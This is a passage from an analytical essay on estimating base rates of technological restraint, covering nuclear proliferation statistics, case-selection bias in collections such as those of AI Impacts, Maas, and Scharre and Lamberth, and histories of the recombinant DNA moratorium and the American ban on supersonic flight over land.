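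These disputes change the percentages far less than the choice of reference class does. If Argentina, Australia and Egypt are all among the 31 countries that explored the bomb and a forecaster removes them, the share that stopped short falls from 68 to 64 per cent, or 18 of 28. Counting 16 launched programmes instead of 17 raises the success rate from 59 to about 63 per cent. But switching from countries that explored the bomb to countries that launched a programme cuts the share that stopped short from 68 to 41 per cent.

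"Programme" is a loose unit in other ways too. Mattiacci and Jones treat pursuit, acquisition and reversal as phases of a process that need not run in one direction. A country that gave up in one decade and built a bomb in the next counts as one success if the unit is a country, but as one stop and one success if the unit is an attempt. The programmes also differed in kind. The political scientist Vipin Narang points out in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* that only the United States and the Soviet Union had a Manhattan Project, a swift race to a large arsenal. Those two are therefore probably a poor starting point for forecasting how long a new programme would take.

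Countries can also stop after getting the bomb. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, republished by Bunk, puts the number of nuclear-armed countries today at nine. The tenth on the 2017 list is South Africa, which dismantled its weapons, so one country in ten has given up an arsenal. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and they agreed to give them up. If they count, four countries in 13 have given up nuclear weapons, and the rate rises from 10 to 31 per cent.

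Whether the states that inherited Soviet warheads should count as having given up nuclear weapons is debatable. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, judges that Ukraine could have integrated the warheads into its own weapons programme, but that staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have made it a pariah just as it was seeking recognition as an independent democracy. But Moscow still controlled the launch codes. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* sensibly works out what renouncing an arsenal involves before surveying the evidence. South Africa is the closer precedent for a forecast about a government that already commands its own weapons, while Ukraine is more useful for a forecast about one that has a quick route to the bomb and powerful neighbours who object.

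The final level is the individual design. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust", which would have spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Maas also lists Teller's bomb, a cruise missile with a nuclear ramjet, and several exotic delivery systems. These cases don't yield a base rate, because nobody has a full list of the designs that engineers proposed.

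It also isn't obvious what a full list would look like. Suppose engineers proposed 40 designs and governments built ten, so that 75 per cent went unbuilt. If 20 of the unbuilt designs were versions of just two ideas, someone who counted each of those ideas once would list 12 unbuilt designs and ten built ones, which makes the unbuilt share about 55 per cent. It's unclear, too, how much anyone wanted some of the unbuilt designs. A bomb meant to destroy a continent has few military uses, so a decision not to build one is weak evidence of restraint.

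The table gives the rate at each level. The figures for exploring, launching and acquiring come from Bleek, who counts 17 launched programmes. The row on giving up weapons excludes the three former Soviet republics.

| What counts as a case | What counts as stopping | Cases | Stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world | Nobody builds a nuclear weapon | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| A country that explored a programme | It acquires no deliverable weapon | 31 | 21 | 68% |
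| A country that launched a programme | It acquires no deliverable weapon | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| A country that acquired weapons | It gives them up | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| A country that acquired weapons | It never uses one in war | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| A proposed design | Nobody builds it | Unknown | Many | Unknown |

### Histories from a distance and from close up

Historians choose units of analysis too, and their choice seems to go with their conclusions. In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa observed that the scholars who attribute historical change to technology are those who take a macro perspective, looking at whole societies over long periods. "They deploy the Machine to make history," he wrote, and he argued that a micro perspective rules out that role for technology. In a 1994 essay he recommended studying the level in between, where organizations such as trade associations and standard-setters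 operate.

*Infrastructure and Modernity* (Edwards, 2003) discusses scales of force, time and social organisation. A history can be large on one of these scales and small on another. For example, a study of one town's power station over a century covers a long time but few people.

Thomas Hughes's history of electricity in Britain has been used to support both views. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, published in American Heritage, Hughes recalls how nervous small-town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for many years, and takes this as evidence that people can tame technology. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who wrote a thesis on technological determinism and later joined Google DeepMind, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Hughes. Dafoe told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that Britain kept its small local power systems because they suited its idea of democracy,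 until war made the extra cost too great and the country moved to a national grid. (Dafoe has the Second World War in mind, but Parliament legislated for the grid in 1926, so the First fits better.) The councils did stop electric power in their own towns for some years, but the delay is hardly noticeable over a century.

Both views can be right, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose each of 20 countries independently has a 10 per cent chance of building some weapon in any decade. A historian of one country would find that it probably did not build the weapon, and that the decision depended on ministers, budgets and luck. But the chance that at least one of the 20 builds it within a decade is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent, and within three decades it is above 99 per cent. The weapon therefore looks inevitable to someone studying all 20 countries over several decades, even though each country's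 decision could easily have gone the other way.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the countries decide independently. If all 20 followed the same treaty or the same superpower, and so always decided alike, the chance in a decade would fall from 88 per cent to 10 per cent. A technology can therefore look inevitable in world histories because countries did not coordinate.

Dafoe thinks the link between method and conclusion is more than arithmetic. In the interview he calls it a "robust empirical finding", and compares macro historians to someone who notices that the water rises whenever the Moon is overhead. Colleagues who study wind and thrown stones might wrongly dismiss the idea because they can see no mechanism. Dafoe's own mechanism, military–economic adaptationism, works by selection. Most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and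 gains an advantage. The others then have to follow or lose resources to that group, so after long enough most of the remaining groups are adopters. An older argument against determinism held that technology merely opens a door, but Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through" it.

His main case is Japan. He says the Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had lost the technology. Some historians dispute that it was lost, since farmers kept using old matchlocks against wild boar, so the case might be better classified as "limited in scale" than "abandoned". The policy lasted some two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated their cannon. A revolution followed within about 15 years, and Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western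 industry. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan had been able to wait so long only because it was an island. If so, the same choice could last centuries in one place and a few years in another, which limits what anyone can infer from a single country.

The theory also explains why close studies seldom find competition at work. Wars are rare, and people usually act before losing one. Dafoe compares this to engineers testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes. Governments likewise adopt a weapon because they can imagine what would happen without it, and a historian who reads the minutes finds officials arguing about prestige and ideas. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a country adopts a technology under no visible pressure, a determinist can always say that it anticipated some. Dafoe acknowledges a version of this problem, noting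 that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness could explain adoption equally well. He also accepts that military competition has weakened in the modern era.

Nuclear weapons don't fit the theory very well. Few technologies have offered a bigger military advantage, yet two-thirds of the countries that explored them went without. Some had an ally's weapons to protect them. But Ukraine's position suggests another reason, that powerful states can punish adoption as well as reward it. Competition then favours whatever the strongest competitors are willing to enforce, which is sometimes restraint. Restraint by the strongest competitors themselves would be much harder to explain this way, because nobody can punish them.

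### Units that fit the answer too well

The most common warning sign is that someone reclassifies a stopped technology as a mere variant once it is raised as a counterexample. A determinist may reply, for example, that Teller's bomb was only a bigger hydrogen bomb, and that states had hydrogen bombs anyway. This can be a fair point, but the determinist must then merge variants in other cases too. If all hydrogen bombs are one technology, then building them was one success for determinism, however many countries did it. Barnett and colleagues count successes by country when they say that many countries built nuclear weapons, so to be consistent they should also count abstentions by country. Of the countries that explored building nuclear weapons, 21 abstained.

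People who believe in restraint can make the opposite mistake and split one decision into several. Maas groups together Excalibur, Zenith Star and Brilliant Pebbles, three American missile defence projects from the last years of the Cold War. A careless reader could count them as three technologies that America gave up, when all three belonged to the same effort.

Circular definitions are harder to spot. In *No True Scotland*, Maas discusses defining a civilisation by familiar features such as monumental stone buildings, roads and a standing army, which makes it true by definition that all civilisations converged on them. A subtler version counts only societies whose inventions led towards the Industrial Revolution. Maas replies that historians still disagree about whether coal, a dense population, the printing press or something else was decisive, so it is unclear which inventions should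 count.

Leaving cases out can be legitimate. Barnett and colleagues exclude nuclear energy because it has good substitutes, and anyone could apply that test to a technology before knowing whether it would spread. The exclusion becomes suspicious only if they apply the test to the technologies that people stopped and not to those that spread. One way to check is to give the definition, without the outcomes, to someone with no stake in the argument and ask them to sort the cases. If their list is very different, the original list was probably not based on the definition.

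### Matching the unit to the decision

The best rule for choosing a unit is to match it to the decision the forecast will inform. A government whose neighbour has already launched a nuclear weapons programme should start from the 17 countries that launched one, of which 59 per cent succeeded. If the neighbour has only begun to discuss the idea, the government should start from the 31 countries that explored it, of which 32 per cent succeeded. A physicist in 1939 who wondered whether the world could avoid nuclear weapons altogether would instead have needed a list of whole technologies that someone had wanted to build.

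Whether to judge restraint country by country or for the whole world usually depends on how many actors it takes to cause the harm. If one is enough, as with an engineered plague, the forecaster has to ask whether anyone will go ahead, and restraint by 19 countries out of 20 is a failure. The same restraint is an excellent result if the harm grows with each new actor, as many diplomats thought the danger of nuclear war did.

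Forecasters should also match the stage and breadth of the technology to the decision. For a law against selling a product, the relevant precedents concern deployment, and cases in which scientists gave up a line of research are of little use. A rule against training AI models above a certain size restricts one way of building AI, so the nearest precedents are restrictions on particular methods. But if the rule is meant to prevent a capability from being developed, the forecaster must also ask whether there is another route to it, as there was for French passengers who wanted a fast train.

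Matching, like Reichenbach's narrowest class, often leaves very few cases. The sensible response is to widen one division at a time and record the rate after each step. For example, one might keep the whole world as the unit but include all dangerous technologies instead of only weapons. If the rate jumps from 20 to 60 per cent, the forecaster should report both numbers and say which division caused the jump.

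## The historical lists and how their cases were chosen

To widen a class of cases step by step, a forecaster needs a list of cases. Nobody keeps a list of every technology that people wanted, could have built and had some reason to stop, so forecasters borrow from collections that researchers made for other purposes. Most of those researchers looked for examples of restraint because they wanted to know why it happens, but estimating how often it happens requires a different set of cases.

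### What the collections contain

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has the most carefully defined list. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* aims to find out when ethical concerns and risks to other people can outweigh a large incentive to pursue a technology. A case qualifies if an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of worries about harms that would not directly affect that actor. A company that drops a product because it loses money does not qualify. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work, so the list depends heavily on what they and their acquaintances know.

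*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which AI Impacts last edited in October 2023, investigates three cases and estimates the value that people gave up in each. The estimate for geoengineering, which here means deliberately cooling the climate, is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. For nuclear power, it is $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. The estimate for these is $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives for the COVID-19 pandemic alone.

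AI Impacts lists eleven more candidates, from chlorofluorocarbons to fracking, that it has not investigated. It puts three others under a separate heading because concern for other people may not explain them. These include the "AI winters", when funding for AI research fell sharply. Investigation may rule out some of the eleven, since dietary restrictions are hardly a technology and airships had to compete with aeroplanes.

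The figures for challenge trials involve a lot of guesswork. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger started from an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion and killed 1.1 to 1.4 million people there over 25 months. He assumed that challenge trials would have brought vaccines two months sooner and took two twenty-fifths of these totals, which gives $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. He then multiplied the money by four and the deaths by six to cover the world. His second method, comparing American deaths in the years before and after vaccines became widely available, gave only about 20,000 lives for the same two months.

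The estimated saving of two months is doubtful too. Heninger assumes that researchers could have finished preparing a challenge trial by July 2020, but he also reports that preparation typically takes at least twelve to eighteen months and could take as few as eight. Even eight months of preparation, starting in January 2020, would have lasted until September. A two-month trial would then have finished in November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial, so the challenge trial would have saved almost no time. Heninger also considers a faster plan, in which volunteers would have met somebody who was already ill, but calls it very speculative.

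The estimates also don't match the admission rule, which concerns value that an actor might have expected to capture. The trillions are benefits to society as a whole, whereas Pfizer or Moderna would probably have made billions of dollars in extra profit from a two-month lead. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this mismatch as the biggest reason to doubt the three cases, since nobody knows whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, so although the list's title suggests that people didn't pursue them, the entry belongs with technologies that people used less or later than they might have.

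Maas's longlist is much larger and looser. Maas, who posts on forums as MMMaas, describes it as a survey of historical delay, restraint and abandonment after development. It has about 160 candidates, many of which still need considerable analysis. He scored them for the strength of the restraint and for how well each case transfers to artificial general intelligence, and labels the scores subjective. Because a delay is enough to qualify, the list can include cases that involved no decision, such as the flying shuttle. His Verfassungsblog essay also includes an AI project, the Strategic Computing Initiative, through which the American military research agency DARPA had hoped to build thinking machines. DARPA decided to end it in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing, but AI development continued.

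Neither list includes failed attempts at restraint, which a forecaster needs as much as the successes. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) include both in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, because they wanted to know why some attempts at arms control work and others do not. Their table has 44 rows, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. They code 25 of the 44, or 57 per cent, as successful or generally successful. Of the rest, six failed, three were short-lived, three collapsed after a period of success, three succeeded in part, and technology overtook one. The outcomes of the last three, all ancient Indian bans, are unknown. A forecaster who drops the unknowns and counts everything except outright failure as a success would get 35 successes out of 41, or 85 per cent.

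Scharre and Lamberth call arms control successful when it restrains how states develop, produce, deploy or use weapons. By that definition, a limit on nuclear missiles can succeed while both sides keep enough of them to destroy each other. Individual ratings are also open to argument. Scharre and Lamberth rate the ban on cluster munitions "generally successful, with some exceptions" in their table, but write in the accompanying history that it has been less successful than the ban on land mines, and that Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia have continued to use the weapons. No country that joined the convention has done so. Whether the ban worked therefore depends on whether it is judged by the conduct of its members or of all countries.

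The codes given to cases also go out of date. Scharre and Lamberth rate the limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals a success, but the last treaty setting those limits, New START, was due to expire in February 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a March 2026 Atlantic Council brief titled "New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't".

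The political scientist Barbara Geddes describes a similar accident in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). The economist Albert Hirschman argued that Chileans would in time learn to control inflation, using figures that ended in 1961. Inflation had just fallen from 33 per cent in 1959 to 5 per cent in 1960, and was 10 per cent in 1961. It soon rose again, and Geddes thinks Hirschman would probably have reached a different conclusion if he had waited a few years.

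Newer collections from environmental policy count publications or policies rather than abandoned technologies. Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of "phase-out" as a bridging concept for sustainability*, reviewed 870 publications about phasing out substances such as mercury, technologies such as combustion engines, and practices such as dumping waste. They found that interest had shifted from hazardous substances to climate change. The review is useful for finding cases, but the number of publications about a phase-out depends on how much it interests academics. The climate policy database described in OECD's *Technology standards* treats bans and phase-outs as a type of policy, so if thirty governments banned the same kind of boiler, that would count as thirty policies even though at most one technology had ended.

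The most recent collection, in *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), covers individual AI systems that their owners abandoned. It includes every case in a public repository of AI incidents whose "response" entry contained one of 13 words, such as "scrapped", "halted" or "withdrawal". Anyone can repeat that search, unlike a brainstorming session. But a system usually has to be in use before it can cause an incident, so most of these cases had reached deployment. The paper therefore also surveys practitioners about projects abandoned earlier. The word list also includes "pause" and "suspension", which will catch some systems that were later resumed.

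A few researchers prefer to study a handful of cases closely. RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. These four cases were picked for their possible lessons, so they can suggest how governance works, but a percentage based on them would be meaningless.

| Collection | What one entry is | Entries | What a base rate would also need |
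|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | A technology that some actor had reason to pursue and did not | 3 investigated, 14 not | Equally tempting technologies that people did pursue |
| Maas | A technology that people delayed, abandoned or never built | About 160 | Technologies that went ahead without delay |
| Scharre and Lamberth | An attempt to restrict a weapon | 44 | Weapons that nobody tried to restrict |
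| Trencher and colleagues | A publication about phase-outs | 870 | The technologies themselves, and similar ones that nobody phased out |

### The missing denominator

A base rate is a fraction, and a list of restrained technologies gives only the numerator. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher has found 40 indisputable cases of technologies that people deliberately held back. The base rate is 40 divided by the number of comparable technologies, restrained or not. If there were 50, people restrained 80 per cent of them. If there were 200, they restrained 20 per cent, and if there were 1,000, only 4 per cent. The list would be the same in each case, so it can't show whether restraint is the normal response to a dangerous technology or a rare exception.

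Checking the entries more carefully does not help much. If half of the 40 were mistakes, the range would run from 40 per cent to 2 per cent, and the highest figure would still be twenty times the lowest. Adding entries doesn't solve the problem either. Maas's 160 candidates would be 80 per cent of a pool of 200 but only 4 per cent of a pool of 4,000.

The pool of comparable technologies is hard to count because "comparable" has no natural boundary. Almost all conceivable machines are worthless, as Grace points out, so including them all would make the rate of restraint meaningless. If the pool is limited to technologies as tempting and as frightening as the atomic bomb, it may contain fewer than ten.

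The denominator in Scharre and Lamberth's table is attempts at control, so the table gives some indication of how often attempts succeed, at least among those that historians remember. It doesn't show how often states restrain a weapon, because states make no attempt to restrict most weapons. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control "the exception rather than the rule". If there were nine unrestricted weapons for every row in the table, the 25 successes would be about 6 per cent of 440 cases instead of 57 per cent of 44. The higher figure would be the right starting point for a diplomat whose treaty is about to come into force, and the lower one for somebody looking at a new weapon that no diplomat has yet discussed.

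Geddes advises drawing cases at random from a pool that is too large to examine. A forecaster could take an old list that somebody compiled with no thought of restraint, such as the technologies named in a military forecast from the 1960s, pick 100 of them at random and find out what became of each. If people had restrained six, the estimate would be 6 per cent, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 13 per cent. A hundred cases chosen this way would narrow the estimate more than another hundred striking examples of restraint. None of the collections above is a random sample of this kind.

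A list without a denominator is still useful, because one good case is enough to refute the claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology. Geddes also argues that studying selected cases can show in detail how something comes about and help identify possible causes, though she denies that such studies can test the theories drawn from them.

### Errors in both directions

The lists can mislead about the causes of restraint as well as its frequency. In Geddes's main example, scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five had grown fast and kept organised labour under control, and concluded that repressing labour helps a poor country grow. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression statistically accounted for 56 per cent of the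 variation in growth in East Asia alone but 7 per cent in the full set, where countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly.

AI Impacts observes that opponents of nuclear power often cite the Fukushima disaster, and opponents of challenge trials cite the notoriously unethical Tuskegee syphilis study. It suspects that such "warning shots" help bring about restraint, but admits that people may simply cite memorable events to support a view they already hold.

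Suppose that 36 of 40 restrained technologies had an early scandal or disaster. Whether scandal made restraint more likely depends on how common it was among comparable technologies that went ahead. If 144 of 160 such technologies also had a scandal, then people restrained 36 of the 180 scandalous technologies. That is 20 per cent, the same as the rate for all 200, so scandal made no difference. If only 16 of the 160 had one, people restrained 36 of 52, or 69 per cent, which suggests that scandal mattered a great deal. A researcher who studies only the 40 restrained technologies cannot tell these situations apart. Choosing cases by outcome can therefore exaggerate the influence of whatever the chosen cases have in common. Similarly, a researcher who studies only failed restrictions, such as the three that Barnett and colleagues cite, may conclude that whatever those three share makes every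 restriction fail.

Geddes's test of a theory about revolutions shows that one can overcorrect. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had used the cases of France, Russia and China to argue that foreign threats help to cause social revolutions. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries with the social structure that the theory requires and found eight serious military defeats, only one of which led to a revolution within twenty years. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, objects that this evidence is compelling only if threats are supposed to be a necessary or sufficient cause, and Skocpol's claim could be that they make revolution more likely. If revolutions followed one defeat in eight but only one in forty peaceful periods, defeat would make them five times as likely. Similarly, a forecaster who finds that seven treaties out of eight failed still needs to know how often states hold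 back without a treaty.

Other errors affect the number of cases, some raising it and others lowering it. Missing records make restraint look rarer than it was. Maas warns that his essay covers only cases with public documentation, and in *No True Scotland* he borrows an example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet high in what is now Peshawar. Lightning burned them down, and hardly anyone today has heard of them. A design that an engineer drew and then set aside is even less likely to be remembered.

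Informal restraint is especially hard to find because it leaves no treaty. Only three of Scharre and Lamberth's 44 rows involve tacit cooperation, and they code all three as successes, though they add that the restraint on anti-satellite weapons is now under threat. The table probably misses failures, because when two armies tacitly avoid a weapon for a year and then start using it, nobody is likely to record that they had held back. So informal restraint is probably more common and less reliable than the table suggests.

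Maas argues that spectacular breakdowns of arms control are also especially memorable. Most people who know any military history have heard of gas in the First World War and the bombing of cities in the Second. Far fewer have heard of the 1971 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons off the seabed, which Scharre and Lamberth count as a success. Someone who relies on the cases that come to mind will therefore tend to underestimate how often restrictions hold.

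Unworkable projects bias the count the other way, toward successful restraint, because a machine that engineers could never have built may still be listed if somebody once spoke against it. Treaties banning weapons from places where few people wanted them have a similar but weaker effect. Scharre and Lamberth say that bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the moon succeeded only because the agreements were clear and the weapons would have had little military value there. Including such bans inflates the success rate for any forecaster whose own case involves a technology that people are strongly tempted to build.

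### Fusion and electric cars

People still disagree about whether the early electric car, one of the most popular examples, was a case of restraint at all. Maas's essay attributes the car's decline to culture, saying that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and liked the idea of touring in them. Readers found this hard to believe. The obvious alternative is that batteries were not good enough, and one reader pointed to a graph showing that their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. A defender of the cultural explanation replied that the two explanations are connected. In this view, electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand crank, and batteries might have improved sooner if more people had wanted the cars.

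The sceptics have the stronger argument, since a fivefold improvement is a much larger and more direct cause than an image problem. But the defender's point about investment is hard to dismiss, because nobody can observe how good batteries would have been in 1950 if the cars had stayed popular.

Fusion power raises the same difficulty. Some people count it as a technology that governments held back, because funding fell and research slowed from the 1970s onwards. Others reply that fusion is very hard and needs enormous specialised equipment. Even if the funding cuts explain the delay, the motive was to save money rather than fear of harm, so fusion would not qualify under AI Impacts' rule. It might qualify under a rule that admits any delay, if someone could show that more money would have produced a working power station.

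Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, observed that debates about selection bias sometimes get bogged down in disagreements and misunderstandings about what outcome the researchers are studying. That has happened here, with one side asking whether better decisions could have brought electric cars and fusion sooner and the other asking whether anyone refused a technology that was ready.

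### Rules for admitting cases

In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) propose that a study include a negative case, one in which the outcome did not happen, only if the outcome was possible there. A scholar of revolutions faces millions of places and years without a revolution, such as Canada in 1890, and most of them are useless as evidence.

For technology, the principle applies to two outcomes, restraint and arrival. In a study of restraint, a technology that went ahead counts as a negative case only if somebody could realistically have stopped it and had a reason to. The zip fastener does not count, because nobody had a reason to stop it. In a study of arrival, a technology that never came counts as a negative case only if it could have worked and somebody wanted it. A base rate of restraint needs both tests. If 760 of the 1,000 technologies in the invented pool never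 worried anybody, excluding them leaves 240, including all 40 restrained cases. If 15 of those 40 could not have worked, excluding them too leaves 225, of which people restrained 25, or 11 per cent.

This is a better figure than either 4 or 80 per cent, but it depends on how worrying a technology must be for the forecaster to count it. A lower threshold that left 500 technologies instead of 240 would reduce the rate to 5 per cent. Possibility is also a matter of degree. In *Appendix F*, a note on negative cases from Cambridge University Press, a researcher who adapted the principle calls it an ideal that is not always practicable, and better suited to theories with yes-or-no conditions than to ones about probability. A forecaster can allow for this by counting a doubtful project as a fraction of a case. For example, a cancelled reactor judged to have had a 30 per cent chance of working would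 count as 0.3 of a case in both the numerator and the denominator.

Whether people could have restrained a technology should be judged by what informed people knew before the outcome. Judging it afterwards can distort the rate of restraint. A determinist might say, for example, that nobody could ever have stopped the atomic bomb, and so leave it out of the pool of technologies that people might have restrained. That would remove a famous failure of restraint and raise the rate, which is presumably the opposite of what the determinist intends.

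Writing down the rule for selecting cases before collecting them helps. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated comparative case studies on a computer and found that selection rules differ greatly in how reliably they lead to correct conclusions about causes. Geddes is a good example of stating rules explicitly. She gave countries a 1 for labour repression if unions could organise freely and strikes were legal and fairly common, and a 4 if unions were illegal or wholly under government control, if strikes never occurred, or if violence against workers was very severe. If a regime had changed, she scored the more recent one unless it had been in power for less than five years. Experts may dispute her scores, but they can see exactly how she assigned them.

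A rule for restrained technologies might admit a case if three conditions were met by a fixed date: a government or company had paid for a prototype or formal design study, at least one independent expert had judged the technology workable, and someone with the power to stop it had proposed doing so because of the harm it might do. The rule does not depend on what happened afterwards. Penicillin and the flying shuttle do not qualify because nobody proposed to stop them. As far as anyone has shown, the same is true of fusion and the electric cars of the 1900s, so the forecaster can leave them out without settling the argument about batteries.

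Somebody still has to apply the rule, and that person should not know the outcome. In blind coding, one researcher prepares a description of each technology from documents written before the decision, and two others rate its value, feasibility and danger separately. Afterwards they compare their ratings. Plain agreement is a poor measure when restraint is rare, so statisticians usually correct it for chance with Cohen's kappa:

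κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders sort 100 cases by whether a decision to hold back was deliberate, and agree on 80. If each calls half the cases deliberate, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a respectable 0.6. If each calls only a tenth of the cases deliberate, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so agreeing on 80 is slightly worse than chance. Maas's scores come from one person who knew both the outcomes and the purpose of the survey, so there is no agreement to measure yet. Blinding coders has limits, because any coder who reads about a secret wartime uranium project will guess how it ended.

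### Premodern societies

An admission rule also needs a limit on how far back the cases may go. Maas argues for a generous one in *No True Scotland*. He rejects several tests that people use to decide which societies were properly technological. Counting only societies that outlasted their rivals, for example, builds in survivorship bias, and counting only those that treated people well would exclude the inventions of every oppressive empire. He prefers a principle from the blogger Scott Alexander, "a single good call rules you in", under which one informative case is enough for a society to count as evidence, however strange the rest of its history looks.

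The most serious objection comes from the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who held that capitalism changed how technology develops. He argued that an "economic force field" guides inventors under capitalism, which makes technical change much easier to explain than it was in ancient China or Rome. If that is right, a shogun's decision about guns reveals little about companies that compete for customers. Maas answers with the historian Peter Perdue's argument that premodern farming societies were far from static, and adds that slow change can make the effects of one invention easier to isolate. He accepts that recent societies may deserve more weight, but thinks the older ones still deserve some.

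Maas's reply shows that premodern cases are informative, but it doesn't fully answer Heilbroner. If technology was more open to chance and choice before capitalism, including premodern cases will raise the apparent rate of restraint. Suppose people restrained 10 of 100 modern technologies and 30 of 60 premodern ones. The modern rate is 10 per cent, the premodern rate is 50 per cent, and pooling the cases gives 25 per cent. If each premodern case counts for a quarter of a modern one, the combined rate is about 15 per cent. A forecaster who includes premodern cases should also report the modern rate separately, so that readers who agree with Heilbroner can use it.

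Old cases are also harder to code. Of the seven cases Scharre and Lamberth include from before the modern era, three have unknown outcomes, but they coded all 37 later ones. The Laws of Manu, an ancient Indian legal text, forbade fire-tipped weapons, but nobody knows whether soldiers obeyed.

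## Five restricted technologies followed to the present

Five restricted technologies come up repeatedly in arguments about inevitability. Their histories are long enough to show where a restriction covered only part of a technology or ended after a researcher stopped looking, which a single row in a list cannot show. The restrictions range from a seven-month moratorium to an American rule that has lasted 53 years. In most of the cases, high cost or technical difficulty explains part of what people credit to restraint.

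### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, working in California, spliced foreign genes into a ring of DNA that bacteria copied as they multiplied. Other biologists worried about the consequences, because the bacterium they all used, *E. coli*, has close relatives living in the human gut. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. They also asked them to put off inserting DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. For ordinary animal genes they asked only for caution. None of these requests had legal force.

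In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could start again in secure laboratories, using bacteria too weak to survive outside. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits, as did the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976 for research it funded. For most of the work, the moratorium therefore lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar, or nearly two years if it ended with the guidelines. For the few forbidden experiments, it lasted until NIH relaxed its rules around 1980.

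Cohen and Boyer's method was cheap and already worked, so neither cost nor technical difficulty held anyone back. Restraint explains nearly the whole gap, which is unusual. But it was an easy test of restraint, because hardly anyone was losing money. Stanford applied for a patent on the method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer's company, Genentech, was founded in 1976. Karpf repeats a story about a 1984 dinner at which Berg asked Genentech's investors where they had been in the 1950s and 1960s, when the basic science needed funding.

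Nobody seems to have broken the moratorium itself, but a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene broke the NIH guidelines in 1977. The team used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by bacteria. The techniques are now routine, and the epidemics that some people feared have not happened.

### Civil supersonic flight over land

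An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military aircraft make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to test the public's reaction. According to CNN's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026), the test helped doom supersonic travel over the United States. Congress cancelled funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country. The rule restricted use rather than development. Companies could still make test flights with special permission, and Concorde could fly to American airports as long as it slowed down before its boom reached the coast.

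The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the official proposal to lift the ban, explains that the agency objected to sonic booms, not to speed itself. In 1973 researchers could not identify a boom that people would accept, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms, so the FAA set the limit at the speed of sound. It said at the time that supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might one day be possible. It proposed noise limits for new supersonic aircraft in 1990, withdrew them in 1994 for lack of research, and proposed new ones in 2020.

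The ban probably explains less of the 53-year gap than its supporters and critics suppose. It did not stop Concorde from crossing the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound, yet only British Airways and Air France bought the aircraft, and it had no successor when it retired in 2003. The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, about three months before the American ban took effect, but the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970, so the airlines may have expected it. Losing every route across the United States also shrank the market that might have paid for a cheaper and quieter successor, though fuel and development costs would have made that aircraft a risky investment anyway.

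There is still some demand for supersonic airliners. *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025), from the Colorado company Boom Supersonic, lists 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture, the company's airliner with 60 to 80 seats. It also lists nearly $1 billion of investment and more than 600 profitable routes. These are the seller's figures, and a pre-order need not commit an airline to buying anything.

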